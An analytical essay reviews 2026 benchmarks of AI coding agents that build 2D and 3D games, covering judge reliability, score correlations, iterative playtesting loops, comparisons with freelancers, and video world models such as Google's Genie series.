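Luo, Wang and colleagues think looking at the running game helps agents, and describe how Kimi K2.6 used screenshots to find misplaced units and missing highlights. But GPT-5.5 scored higher than Kimi, even though it took an average of only two screenshots per task and Kimi took 21. Screenshots probably help a given model find certain faults, but they don't make up for a difference in ability between models.

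### What the judge misses

The benchmark covers only small 2D games in one engine. It excludes multiplayer, large physics simulations and long production, and it doesn't measure whether a game is fun. It also doesn't assess audio, so the judge marks the five rhythm games without hearing them. An agent could therefore omit audio, one of the six facets in Liapis's scheme, without losing points.

The judge's scores are consistent, but they differ from people's. When Luo, Wang and colleagues had it score the same recordings ten times for two families of games, the standard deviation was about half a point or less on the 100-point scale. In a small comparison covering 13 of Kimi K2.6's games, the judge gave an average of 26.0 and people gave 22.7. Compared with people, the judge scored about six points higher on art and five higher on content, but six lower on functional visuals. Its total for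 idle games was almost nine points higher than theirs.

All 13 games came from a model with low scores, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate the judge is for a game that scores 76. GPT-5.5 also judged its own games along with those of other models, and Luo and colleagues warn that language models may favour their own output, although GPT-5.5 still ranked Opus 4.7 first.

The art scores may be more trustworthy than the mechanics scores, because the judge watches video, and a video can show a character picking up a key without showing whether the game recorded it. In another test that the survey describes, people labelled whether particular behaviours worked in 100 games made by agents. Programs that checked the running game matched these labels with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 78% for a model watching video. For visual quality, a model with a rubric ranked 200 clips,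 and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with people's.

### Whether making games is one ability or several

If making games takes a single general ability, an agent that is good at one part should be good at the others. Luo, Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern by correlating category scores across the games that one agent made. A correlation of 1 means that scores in two categories rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

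For Kimi K2.6, mechanics scores correlated at 0.61 with content depth and 0.53 with functional visuals, but art and functional visuals correlated at only 0.11. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains, which is about 37% for mechanics and depth and 1% for art and functional visuals. With 140 games, a correlation of 0.11 is too small to distinguish from zero.

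In MiMo-V2.5-Pro's games, the category scores were more closely related. Art had correlations of 0.56 with mechanics, 0.39 with depth and 0.26 with functional visuals. Part of this could be due to five games that scored zero in every category because MiMo supplied no recordings, which inflates the correlations. Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to make games is "partially factorized", meaning it consists of several partly separate skills.

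The scores for each family suggest another explanation for the low correlation:

| Model | Strategy: functional visuals | Strategy: art | Idle: functional visuals | Idle: art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 44 | 21 | 16 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 27 | 28 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63 | 31 | 23 | 59 |

All three models scored higher on functional visuals than on art in strategy games, and lower in idle games. Across all 15 families, Kimi's average scores in the two categories correlate at about −0.5. Models from three companies are unlikely to share the same odd mix of skills, so the pattern probably comes from the tasks or their rubrics. A readable grid may be easier to make than an attractive one, or the idle-game rubrics may be stricter about readability. Either would lower the correlation without showing that the agent has two separate skills.

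Comparing different agents gives almost the opposite result. Across the 16 set-ups in the survey, results on art and functional visuals have a correlation of about 0.99. This comparison is closer to the method of psychologists, who look for evidence of general intelligence by checking whether people who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others. By that standard, the agents seem to differ mainly in a single ability.

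But category scores can rise together without any single ability behind them. Training larger models on more data usually improves many skills at once, and an agent that fails to deliver a working game gets zero in all four categories. The 16 agents' scores also range widely, from 2 to 76 points, which makes it easy for scores in two categories to rise together.

A high correlation also can't show how broad an ability is. If someone tested every chess program of the past 50 years, those that played better openings would probably also play better endgames. The correlation could be close to 1 even though the programs could only play chess. GameCraft-Bench has the same limitation because it contains only small 2D games.

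A low correlation doesn't rule out general intelligence either. A person with broad abilities who has two hours to make each game might spend all of that time on the rules in one game and on the art in another. Their scores for rules and art could even be negatively correlated.

Researchers could run two other experiments. They could test whether models with similar scores on unrelated work still differ in how well they make games. Such a difference would suggest a skill specific to games. They could also give an agent a better art generator and measure which scores rise. If only the art score rose, that would support the view that developers can improve a game-making agent one specialized component at a time. But the rubrics overlap, so better pictures can also raise the mechanics score, which would make the result harder to interpret.

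### Repeated testing and repair

GameCraft-Bench's standard test gives an agent a single session, with no later rounds of playtesting. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into loops. In each loop, a planner chooses a small goal based on the description, the current game and the latest test report. A developer carries it out, and a tester that didn't write the code examines the result. All three are copies of the same model with different instructions. Each plan has to add something new as well as fix known problems, because agents can otherwise get stuck making small repairs.

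After three loops, the scores of three models rose by 16.6 to 22.1 points, without any change to the models. These tests used the 45-task subset, so the scores aren't comparable with those from all 140 tasks.

In *Recursive Game Creator*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the same subset with a different kind of playtester. This playtester writes small programs that choose moves from the game's internal state, so it can play quickly without interpreting a picture for each move. One program might rush to the end while another explores. A reviewer then studies the results and screenshots, compares the new version with the old one without knowing which is which, and recommends changes.

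| Set-up on the 45 tasks | One agent alone | After loop 1 | After loop 2 | After loop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues' loop | 49.58 | 59.71 | 64.84 | 71.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Chen and colleagues' loop | 71.26 | 72.70 | 75.35 | 77.89 |

With three loops, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much newer Astra did alone. Astra gained only 6.6 points from its loops, perhaps because a stronger model already catches more of its own mistakes, but the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Three loops also take more computing than a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from that and not from dividing up the roles.

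Revision can also make games worse. Astra's action games scored 73.3 without the loop and 68.0 after the first round, then rose to 77.6 by the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that controls, collisions, combat and progression depend on one another, so it can take several rounds to get a change right.

Chen and colleagues also tested Astra on GameASG-Bench, a set of 47 browser-game tasks in which a game succeeds only if it passes every required check. Without the loop, the games that ran passed an average of 87% of their checks, but only 9 of the 47 games succeeded. With the loop, the average rose to 93%, and 25 games succeeded. As in the earlier calculation for a six-part game, a small improvement in the reliability of each part can greatly increase the chance that the whole game succeeds. However, Astra reached 26 successes without the loop when it used a setting that allows more reasoning,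 so repeated playtesting is not the only way to get this improvement.

### Narrower tests in Godot, Unreal and Unity

Most work on a large game consists of changing an existing project. Several benchmarks test this by giving an agent an unfinished project and one specific task. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from online tutorials, and *GameEngineBench* (2026) tests changes to C++ code in Unreal Engine 5. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares a test for the Unity engine, made by staff at Unity's Chinese branch and their collaborators, with earlier tests, including GameLogicBench.

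| Test | Engine | Tasks | What the agent works on | How a task is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameDevBench | Godot | 333 | Jobs from tutorials, such as animation or character controls | Automatic tests, pass or fail |
| GameLogicBench | Godot | 72 | Game logic, from existing code and games | Automatic tests of the game's state at each time step |
| GameEngineBench | Unreal | 110 | C++ changes in existing projects | Hidden tests that a language model reviews |
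| UnityBench-Mini3D | Unity | 77 | Scenes, animation, physics, menus and effects in small 3D projects | 1,178 automatic tests, with partial credit |

When GameDevBench came out, the best agent solved 53.8% of its tasks. Luo and colleagues list newer results, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 70.6%, plus or minus 4.9 points. The scores of GPT-6.1 Sol (70.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (68.8%) are too close to that to show which model is better. Solutions require more than three times as many changed lines of code as in earlier software benchmarks, but the tutorials behind the tasks are public, so models may have seen some of the answers in training.

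In the original tests, agents succeeded on 51.4% of gameplay tasks but only 33.0% of 2D graphics tasks. Giving them images or video of the running game consistently improved their results. Because the researchers compared the same model with and without this visual feedback, the improvement is better evidence of its value than the number of screenshots in GameCraft-Bench.

GameEngineBench's summary reports that even top models struggle with its Unreal tasks. In UnityBench-Mini3D, Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, allowing one hour per task. On average, the models passed 80.9% of the tests on easy tasks, 35.2% on hard ones and 57.7% overall. Before testing any agents, the researchers confirmed that a correct solution to each task scored 100% and the untouched project scored zero.

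Claude Opus 5, using software designed for Unity, averaged 68.8%. It passed 87% of the tests on particles and shaders (small programs that control how surfaces look) but only 49% of those on building scenes, such as painting a racing circuit onto terrain. Scenes may be harder because they require judging where things should go, whereas a shader is mostly code. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 61.7% with the same software at about $4 per task, compared with $50 for Opus 5, so a studio with thousands of simple jobs might prefer the weaker model.

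On hard tasks, Opus 5 passed 46.5% of the tests. Because this figure includes partial credit, Opus 5 could have finished a much smaller share of the hard tasks completely. Each task is also a single small job that a person chose and described in writing.

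## Long 3D builds judged by players

Most of the tests described so far give an agent an hour or two, and a program or another model does nearly all the judging. *3D GameDev Arena* lets agents work for much longer on larger games. People then play two games made from the same description, without knowing which system made which, and vote for the one they prefer.

### From an empty folder to a 3D game

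The benchmark has 108 tasks in 14 genres, drawn from popular commercial games. A whole commercial game would be far too big, so each task covers a vertical slice, such as one boss fight in the style of *Monster Hunter* or a two-lap race in the style of the arcade racer *Crazyracing KartRider*. The harder tasks are all 3D, and some of the easier ones are 2D.

Each description is 2,500 to 5,100 words long and specifies most of the design. The description of a duel based on *League of Legends* sets the match length at 8 to 15 minutes, gives the enemy base 2,500 hit points, and makes the base immune to damage while its turret stands. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can build a game that somebody else has designed.

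The agent starts with no code or art and has to build a game that runs in a browser, using any technology. It writes a plan, then carries it out with subagents, which are copies of the model with narrower jobs, and keeps a written record of progress. It searches the web for free 3D models and can generate up to five with Meshy, a commercial service. The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours and 692 to 1,067 tool calls, depending on the system. The longest build used 608 pictures, 3D models and other assets.

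The benchmark covered four pairs of model and harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. GLM-5.3 ran in Zcode and Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI.

### Tests, recordings and votes

The first measure is functional. Before any game exists, an agent turns the description into a list of criteria and splits each one into smaller requirements. Other agents later write tests to suit each finished game's code. If an attack's wind-up must take 30% of its total time, the test might read a stored duration in one game and compare two timestamps in another. A requirement is met only if every test for it passes, and a criterion with five of its seven requirements met earns five-sevenths of a point. The score is the average over all criteria that the testing agents could evaluate, multiplied by 100. The tests check the game's internal state but not the image on screen, so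 a game could get full marks with its camera stuck behind a wall.

For the second measure, an agent plays the game in a browser and records short, silent clips of important moments, such as the start of the main scene or the results screen. A judge model then gives two scores:

- 3D presentation is about whether players can see what is happening and what matters. The judge compares the clips side by side with those of four reference games.
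- Playability is about whether an action gets a clear response (control) and whether the player knows what to do next (flow). The judge rates each moment from 1 to 5.

The playing agent reached only 37% of the recorded moments by ordinary play. For the rest, it used a tool that could set the game's state directly. As in GameCraft-Bench, a good rating for one of these moments therefore doesn't show that players can reach it. But leaving these moments out hardly changes the playability scores.

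The third measure comes from the votes. A simple percentage of wins would favour a system that happened to meet weak opponents, so the developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians designed for paired comparisons. It gives each system a strength, and the chance that system A beats system B depends only on the difference between their strengths a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

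A computer finds the strengths that best fit the votes. A system's preference score is then its average chance of beating each of the others, as a percentage.

Suppose three systems have strengths of 1, 0 and −1. The first has a 73% chance of beating the second and an 88% chance of beating the third, so its score is about 81. The second scores 50 and the third 19. If nine-tenths of the first system's matches were against the third, it would win about 87% of them, but its score would still be about 81.

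The model assigns each system a single strength across all 108 tasks, so it can't represent a system that makes excellent racing games and poor strategy games. Ties and votes that both games are bad count as half a win for each side. The scores therefore rank the four systems against each other but don't show whether people would choose to play any of their games. The comparison included no human-made games.

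### A near tie on the tests and a clear winner with players

| Model | Functional | 3D presentation | Playability | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The best system met less than two-thirds of the functional requirements, even though each task covered only a slice of a game and came with a detailed design. This shortfall is serious for a large game, because existing parts have to work before anyone can build on them.

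Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the functional tests, but people strongly preferred Astra's games. Based on the published scores, Astra would win about 82% of its matches against Kimi K3 and about 76% against GLM-5.3, counting each tie as half a win. Kimi K3 would win about 41% of its matches against GLM-5.3, even though it did better than GLM-5.3 on all the automatic measures.

The developers conclude that correct code isn't enough to make a game people prefer. This is surely true, but the preference scores look more precise than they are. *3D GameDev Arena* gives neither the number of votes nor margins of error for them, though its appendix requires a completed study to report both. The ten-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could be noise. The gap between these two and the OpenAI models is much larger, but its exact size is uncertain.

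The functional tie also has a weakness, because the four systems' averages cover different subsets of the tasks. The developers also compared playtesting scores on shared tasks only, and there Astra led Kimi K3 by 17.8 points for presentation (95% interval 12.4 to 23.2) and 5.2 points for playability. They report no such comparison for the functional scores, so Kimi K3 might have had easier tasks.

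They also point out that the systems differ more on measures closer to the player. The best and worst systems are about 14 points apart on function and 43 on preference. These scales measure different things, though, and a large gap in preference can come from a small but consistent difference in quality. If every Astra game were slightly better than its rival and all voters noticed, Astra would win 100% of its matches.

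The recordings show some of the faults that functional tests miss. In a running game made by GLM-5.3, a tutorial panel kept covering the runner and the nearby track. That game scored 17.2 for presentation, the score a game gets if it clearly loses every comparison with the reference games. GLM-5.3's median presentation score was also 17.2. Players still seem to have liked its games at least as much as Kimi K3's. The developers attribute this to the judge seeing only short clips without sound, while people played whole sessions.

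### What the agents did during the long builds

One argument that making a game requires general intelligence is that the maker has to remember its goals and decisions over a long project. To test this over a period of hours, the developers had another AI agent review about 8% of each run's actions and decide whether they served the task. Between 96% and 100% of the reviewed actions did, depending on the system, even though the harnesses had shortened the agents' working context several times. In Kimi K3's largest tasks, lapses were most common in the first quarter of the run. In many of them, the agent broke a rule about how to work, such as an instruction to plan before writing code.

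The agents could also adapt. In the last quarter of its largest builds, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in 91.4% of the reviewed actions, down from 100%. Nearly all the other actions still served the task, typically because someone had approved an addition.

Forgetting the goal therefore doesn't explain the poor games. The written plans and progress records probably helped, which supports the view that software around a model can partly make up for its weak memory. But an agent still counts as working on the task when it spends an hour failing to fix a camera. The reviews also didn't measure whether late parts of a game were consistent with early ones, which matters for a game that takes three years to make.

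The logs show a clearer difference in how the agents tested their work:

| Model | Median lines of code | Debugging commands per game | Code checks and unit tests | Full builds with tests | Quick browser checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,328 | 185 | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,885 | 121 | 11.2% | 76.8% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 7,572 | 168 | 63.5% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13,824 | 120 | 63.4% | 15.2% | 21.1% |

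Code checks and unit tests examine parts of the program without displaying the game. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 used them for most of their debugging, while the OpenAI models mostly built and tested the whole game. The developers conclude that testing the running game leads to games people prefer, because it exposes misplaced collision shapes, bad camera angles and awkward controls.

The figures for quick browser checks fit this explanation less well. If the percentages apply to the average game, Kimi K3 ran about 28 of these checks and GLM-5.3 about 25, compared with 14 or 15 for each of the OpenAI models. So the association with preference depends on the full builds. These include tests of several parts together, but an agent can't learn how the game looks or feels from a successful build alone.

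The two preferred systems also share a developer and a harness, and each model ran in only one harness. With only four systems, almost anything the OpenAI pair has in common will be associated with winning votes, including their shorter code. The developers suggest that agents lose track of shared data in large files, so later changes break earlier features, but a better model might both write shorter code and make better games. To identify the cause, researchers could run all four models in every harness. They could also tell Kimi K3 to test complete builds and see whether its games win more votes.

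### 3D models and controls

Of the agents that had a 3D generator available, only Astra got generated models into working games, and it averaged less than one per game. The instructions partly explain this, since they told agents to look for free models first. But the OpenAI systems used hardly any downloaded models either. They built their scenes mostly from simple shapes such as boxes and spheres, and players preferred the results. This suggests that joining specialists is not mostly a matter of having good enough generators.

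Kimi K3 used an average of 13 downloaded models and 60 simple shapes per game, more than any other system. The developers suspect that the downloaded models hurt its presentation scores, because each has its own size and orientation, which the agent has to match to the scene. Generated models have the same problem, and any that are meant to move must also be connected to the game's controls. A better 3D model generator would do only part of this work. Something would still have to coordinate the parts, although a program with good rules for size, orientation and collisions might do much of that without being generally intelligent.

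The agents' menus and transitions were also clearer than their controls. Flow scored higher than control in 86% of all games, and the difference was similar for all four systems. The judge uses different descriptions for the two scales, so a 4 for flow may not mean the same as a 4 for control. Low scores are easier to interpret. About half of GLM-5.3's games averaged below 3 for control, a level at which players have to guess whether a key press did anything.

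A likely reason, according to the developers, is that menus and stage transitions resemble ordinary web pages, which models handle well. A sword swing needs the input, animation, camera and enemy's reaction to work together within a fraction of a second. The weakness appears where the parts of a game depend most closely on one another, as the case for general competence would predict. But it might also come from a lack of practice with real-time control, which further training could fix.

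### Fifteen models in one harness

*GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the harness problem by running all 15 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It tests them on making 97 browser games, 44 of them in 3D. As in the arena, the agents start without templates or art. An automated evaluator reads the code and plays the game to score completeness (the required features) and richness (extra features). People score player experience and visual quality.

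| Model | Completeness | Richness | Player experience | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 | 62.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 75.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.6 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 62.9 |

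Kimi K3 came third here, and people rated its games above those of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the only model that scored higher on 3D games than on 2D ones, while the average across all models fell from 65.9 for 2D to 60.1 for 3D. These results are a reason not to attribute Kimi K3's poor arena result to the model alone. They don't prove that the harness held it back there, because the OpenAI model was older than those in the arena and the tasks were different.

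The automatic and human scores also agreed much more closely than in the arena. Their correlation across the 15 models was 0.898, so the automatic scores account for about 81% of the variation in the human ones. Better code and better games usually go together when the models range from weak to strong, but the automatic scores are less useful among models of similar ability. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 67 for completeness and richness and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 65, while human judges gave them averages of 73 and 61.

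Claude Opus 5 also added far more to its games than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, without making them much more enjoyable. Its richness score was 22.4 points higher, but its player experience score was only 0.4 points higher. This suggests that adding content isn't enough to make a game fun, although the evidence comes from one pair of models.

All 15 models scored lower for richness than for completeness. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in GameCraft-Bench, where models did better on mechanics than on content depth. Richness scores were lower partly because Chen, Hong and colleagues compiled each game's list of extras from whatever the 15 models had added, so a game lost points for leaving out other models' ideas.

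### Finding faults that nobody has reported

The arena's agents had to find their own mistakes, but nobody knows how many each game contained. *GameXpert-Bench* has a separate repair test that controls this number. Its developers put 19 to 27 bugs into each of 50 working game levels. In one version of the test, the agent gets a list of all the faults. In the other, it is told only about faults of presentation or taste and must find other problems, such as reversed controls and impassable obstacles, on its own. A repair counts if the fault is gone and the agent hasn't broken anything related to it.

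The second version is closer to what the coordinator in an automated studio would have to do. Chen, Hong and colleagues report that models differed sharply when the bugs were hidden, and that few repaired nearly everything in a level. Agents followed explicit requests more reliably than they found bugs or kept old features working while making changes. A large game has many more bugs in total, and nobody can list them for the agent in advance, though a single level in an ordinary project is unlikely to have 19 new ones at once.

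In a third test, the agent gets six requests in a row to improve a game. Leading agents often kept the requested features through all six rounds, but they didn't always preserve the core gameplay. This matters for games that take several years to make, because developers revise finished work every month.

### Comparison with paid professionals

The game generation table in *GameXpert-Bench* contains only models, although the paper's full title is about how far coding agents are from expert game development. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI directly with professionals, though across many kinds of work. Its 240 freelance projects include game development, architecture and video production. Each comes with the client's instructions and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether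 a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the Scale Labs leaderboard with 21.25%, which would be 51 of the 240 projects. Part of the rise up to July may come from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises each piece of work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

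These percentages cover all the projects together, so they don't show how often an AI-made game would satisfy a client. In the first results, Mazeika and colleagues mention web games that worked but had graphics below a professional standard, and they list game development among the areas where agents couldn't check their own work properly. Agents did better with single parts, such as sound effects for a retro video game. This matches the arena's results fairly well, since a client can judge a sound effect alone, while a game also has to work as a whole.

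The index also gives a reason to be careful with automatic judges. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its average matched human decisions on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. If the judge models in game benchmarks have the same weakness, their rankings may be sound even where their scores for the newest models' games are too high.

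Even very high scores on the index wouldn't show that AI could replace a studio. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas a studio's staff have to work out what needs doing next. The index also leaves out work that requires a team.

On the other hand, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as playtesting a real-time game. The obstacle is probably judging how a game plays at full speed, since the arena's agents were clearly able to start their games and run them in a browser.

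## Games generated as video by a trained model

A world model is a neural network that generates a playable scene as video, without the program a coding agent would write or the game engine that would run it. It predicts each frame from the previous ones and the player's latest input. If the player pushes the stick forward to approach a castle, the network draws the castle slightly larger in the next frame. It doesn't need a 3D model of the castle or a formula for gravity, because its training videos show many buildings getting closer and objects falling.

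If world models worked well enough, one network could replace a game's engine, physics simulation and graphics. They are an awkward case for both sides of the dispute because they are far from generally intelligent but don't specialise in one part of a game.

### How a network learns to be a game

The training data is video of people or programs playing, preferably with a record of the buttons they pressed. GameNGen, a Google model from 2024, learned the 1993 shooter *Doom* from recordings of a program playing it. *Position* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows a sequence in which the player moves, turns, opens a door and attacks, with the network drawing every frame.

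Microsoft's Muse followed in 2025. According to NYU Tandon's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?*, it learned from 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) of play in *Bleeding Edge*, a game by the studio Ninja Theory. Microsoft could collect this data only because Ninja Theory had already made the game. Muse has the modest purpose of generating video of an idea in play so that designers can see it before they program it.

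Yu and colleagues note that video is abundant, but little of it comes with a record of actions such as button presses. Developers have two ways to deal with this shortage. They can train a second network to compare successive frames and sort the changes into a few types, which then serve as buttons. The first Genie model, from Google DeepMind, learned to control 2D scenes this way. Or they can teach a model its controls on one game and apply them elsewhere, as GameFactory does with controls learned from *Minecraft*.

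In symbols, if xᵢ is frame number i and aᵢ is the player's input at that moment, the network learns the probabilities

P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

The bar means "given", and k is the number of earlier frames the network can use. During play, the system generates a likely next frame, shows it, adds it to the list of earlier frames and repeats. Many systems generate each frame by diffusion, guided by the frames before it.

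To run at 24 frames per second, the system has to do all of this in about 42 milliseconds per frame. A common way to save time is distillation, which trains a faster network to imitate a slower one in fewer steps. Yu and colleagues cite a distilled model that produced about 9.4 frames per second on a single graphics chip, and they warn that this result gives little indication of the work needed to reach 60 frames per second in high definition with reliable controls.

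The size of k matters just as much, because the model cannot use anything that has dropped out of the list. Playing Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft* from the companies Decart and Etched, Willison (2024) found that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost his previous surroundings and generated a new world. The network also uses its own output as input, so a small mistake in one frame affects the next. Researchers call the gradual buildup of these mistakes drift.

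### The Genie models

Google DeepMind's later Genie models build 3D worlds from a description or a picture. Genie 2 could remember some things that were out of view, but PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) describes player movement in Genie 2 as minimal.

In an example from Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), Genie 3 keeps the trees beside a building the same when the player looks away and back. The model has no stored 3D map, so this consistency comes entirely from earlier frames. Players can also trigger events by typing them, such as a change in the weather, but they can take only a narrow range of actions directly.

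In January 2026, Google released Project Genie to some paying subscribers in the United States. Users sketch a world with an image generator, choose a first-person or third-person view, and walk, ride, drive or fly through it. TechSpot compares the controls to a PC game's usual keyboard controls. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) concede in *Project Genie* that characters can respond late or badly and that the worlds don't always follow the prompt or real physics. Gizmodo thought it too early to say that the tool would put game developers out of business.

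Google released Genie 4 to selected testers in October 2026 and to subscribers and outside developers in November. It generates sound along with the picture, including characters' replies to the player, and players can change the world by typing as they move through it. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* names a rival, Runway's GWM Worlds 2, that also responds to the player and generates audio.

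Published figures for how long a Genie 4 world lasts differ. The Indian Express gave up to two minutes in October, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "a few minutes". After the November release, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported that Google's model page put continuous control at about one minute. There is also little independent evidence on quality. LSDI's *Genie 4 arriva nella Gemini API* notes that Google's announcement for developers includes no comparative benchmarks.

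| System | Picture | How long it lasts | What the player can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 (2024) | 360p | 10 to 20 seconds | A small set of actions | PetaPixel |
| Genie 3 (2025) | 720p, 24 frames per second | A few minutes, with visual memory of about one minute | Move around, type events | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Project Genie at launch (January 2026) | 720p, about 24 frames per second | 60 seconds | Move around, turn the camera | TechSpot, Rivas and colleagues |
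| Genie 4 (November 2026) | 720p, 24 frames per second, with sound | About one minute | Move around, type changes, talk to characters | LSDI, Mynavi News |

Genie 4 improves on Genie 3 in realism, sound and control, but its stated resolution and frame rate are no higher, and sessions didn't get longer. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends Genie 3 for longer runs, since Genie 3 now allows up to three minutes per world and lets users link several worlds. Realism and duration may be competing for the same computing power.

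Even three minutes is very short for a game. A 40-hour role-playing game lasts 2,400 minutes, and its players expect a bridge they burned in the first hour to still be gone in the thirtieth. Linking worlds would extend the session, but the information that the bridge burned would have to carry over from one world to the next. A conventional game keeps track of this by saving a single value, burned or not burned.

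### The proposal to build game engines on video

Yu and colleagues argue that the next generation of game engines should be built around interactive video generation despite these weaknesses. Video models learn how a huge variety of things look and move, from data that is far easier to find than 3D models. Yu and colleagues also hypothesize that research can close the remaining gaps in memory, control and speed.

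They call the video model the "core" because it produces the visible world, but it doesn't have to store everything. They favour a mixed record in which recent frames preserve visual detail, a 3D structure keeps the geometry fixed, and ordinary variables hold the player's health, inventory and progress. They would also leave collisions between solid objects to a conventional physics engine and use the video model for things that are hard to write as formulas, such as flames, cloth or the way a person flinches.

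This proposal is more cautious than it first appears, because it keeps the rules, the inventory and much of the physics in ordinary software. The video model is partly a new kind of renderer, but one that can produce animations nobody made in advance, which could save a lot of work. A game with six ways of moving, four states of injury and ten objects to carry has 240 combinations, each of which might need its own animation. Engines avoid most of this work by blending animations, but the results can look wrong, and studios cut rare actions, such as climbing clumsily over a fence, because they cost too much. A video model might generate any of these on request.

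The proposal's strongest competitor is a language model that writes code and commissions content for a conventional engine. Yu and colleagues expect that approach to reach a limit, because it assembles games from a limited stock of parts and because explicit rules fail in situations nobody planned for. I don't find this convincing. A system that can generate a new 3D model whenever it needs one doesn't have a fixed stock. Players also often want rigid rules, such as a locked door that stays locked even when it looks as though a kick should open it. Yu and colleagues accept that conventional engines will remain better for competitive games that depend on precision, and that the two approaches will coexist for a long time.

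They divide the future engine into six modules. Five of them (generation, control, memory, dynamics and intelligence) create a world that responds to the player. The sixth, gameplay, adds goals, rewards, penalties and limits, and they call it the least mature. Automated playtesting, changing rules and the pacing of difficulty are unsolved, and they leave to future work the design of the core activity and of what keeps people playing. These are mostly the same jobs described as the hardest to automate in the case for general competence.

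Their roadmap has five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | People make all the content and rules |
| 1 | AI helps to make content, which people check before release |
| 2 | The engine generates a physically plausible world during play |
| 3 | Causes and effects stay consistent over long sessions |
| 4 | The world develops by itself, with characters forming governments or trade networks |

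Yu and colleagues say that many current systems approach level 2 but need better physics and must handle more unfamiliar situations. They tentatively expect level 2 in about 2029 to 2031 and level 4 in about 2036 to 2041. One of their tests for level 3 is that a character killed in the first minute must not reappear in the eleventh. Genie 3 and Genie 4 can't be tested this way in a single run, because their runs end before the eleventh minute.

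### What happens far from the training data

In NYU Tandon's article on Muse, Togelius accepts that simulations work well with massive training data but objects that "if you move far beyond what's been recorded, simulations generally stop behaving well."

The bucket trick in *Skyrim* shows why this matters. The trick worked because the engine applied a general rule about what blocks a character's view. A world model trained on recordings made before any player tried the trick would have to predict what a shopkeeper does with a bucket on his head. It might show him taking it off, which would look natural but differ from how the original game behaves. Recordings mostly show what players usually do, but much of the pleasure of a large game comes from trying something else.

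Yu and colleagues weren't replying to Togelius, but their paper contains two answers to this objection. The first is to train on more recordings. Muse learned from a single game, whereas a model trained on a vast range of video encounters far fewer situations that are entirely new to it. The published examples of Genie 4 include a landscape made of stained glass and a race between dragons, which no camera has filmed. These demonstrations are hand-picked, but they suggest that a model can combine familiar appearances and movements in new ways.

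Changing how a generated game looks is easier than changing its rules, though. Suppose a designer wants gravity to reverse whenever the player picks up a red stone. In an engine, that takes a few lines of code, and the rule then applies in every room. A world model may have no single value for gravity that the designer can change. Yu and colleagues call this kind of adjustment an often overlooked problem and suggest training on artificial video labelled with its physical settings. Developers would probably make that video by running a conventional simulation many times with different settings, so training the world model would still require a conventional engine.

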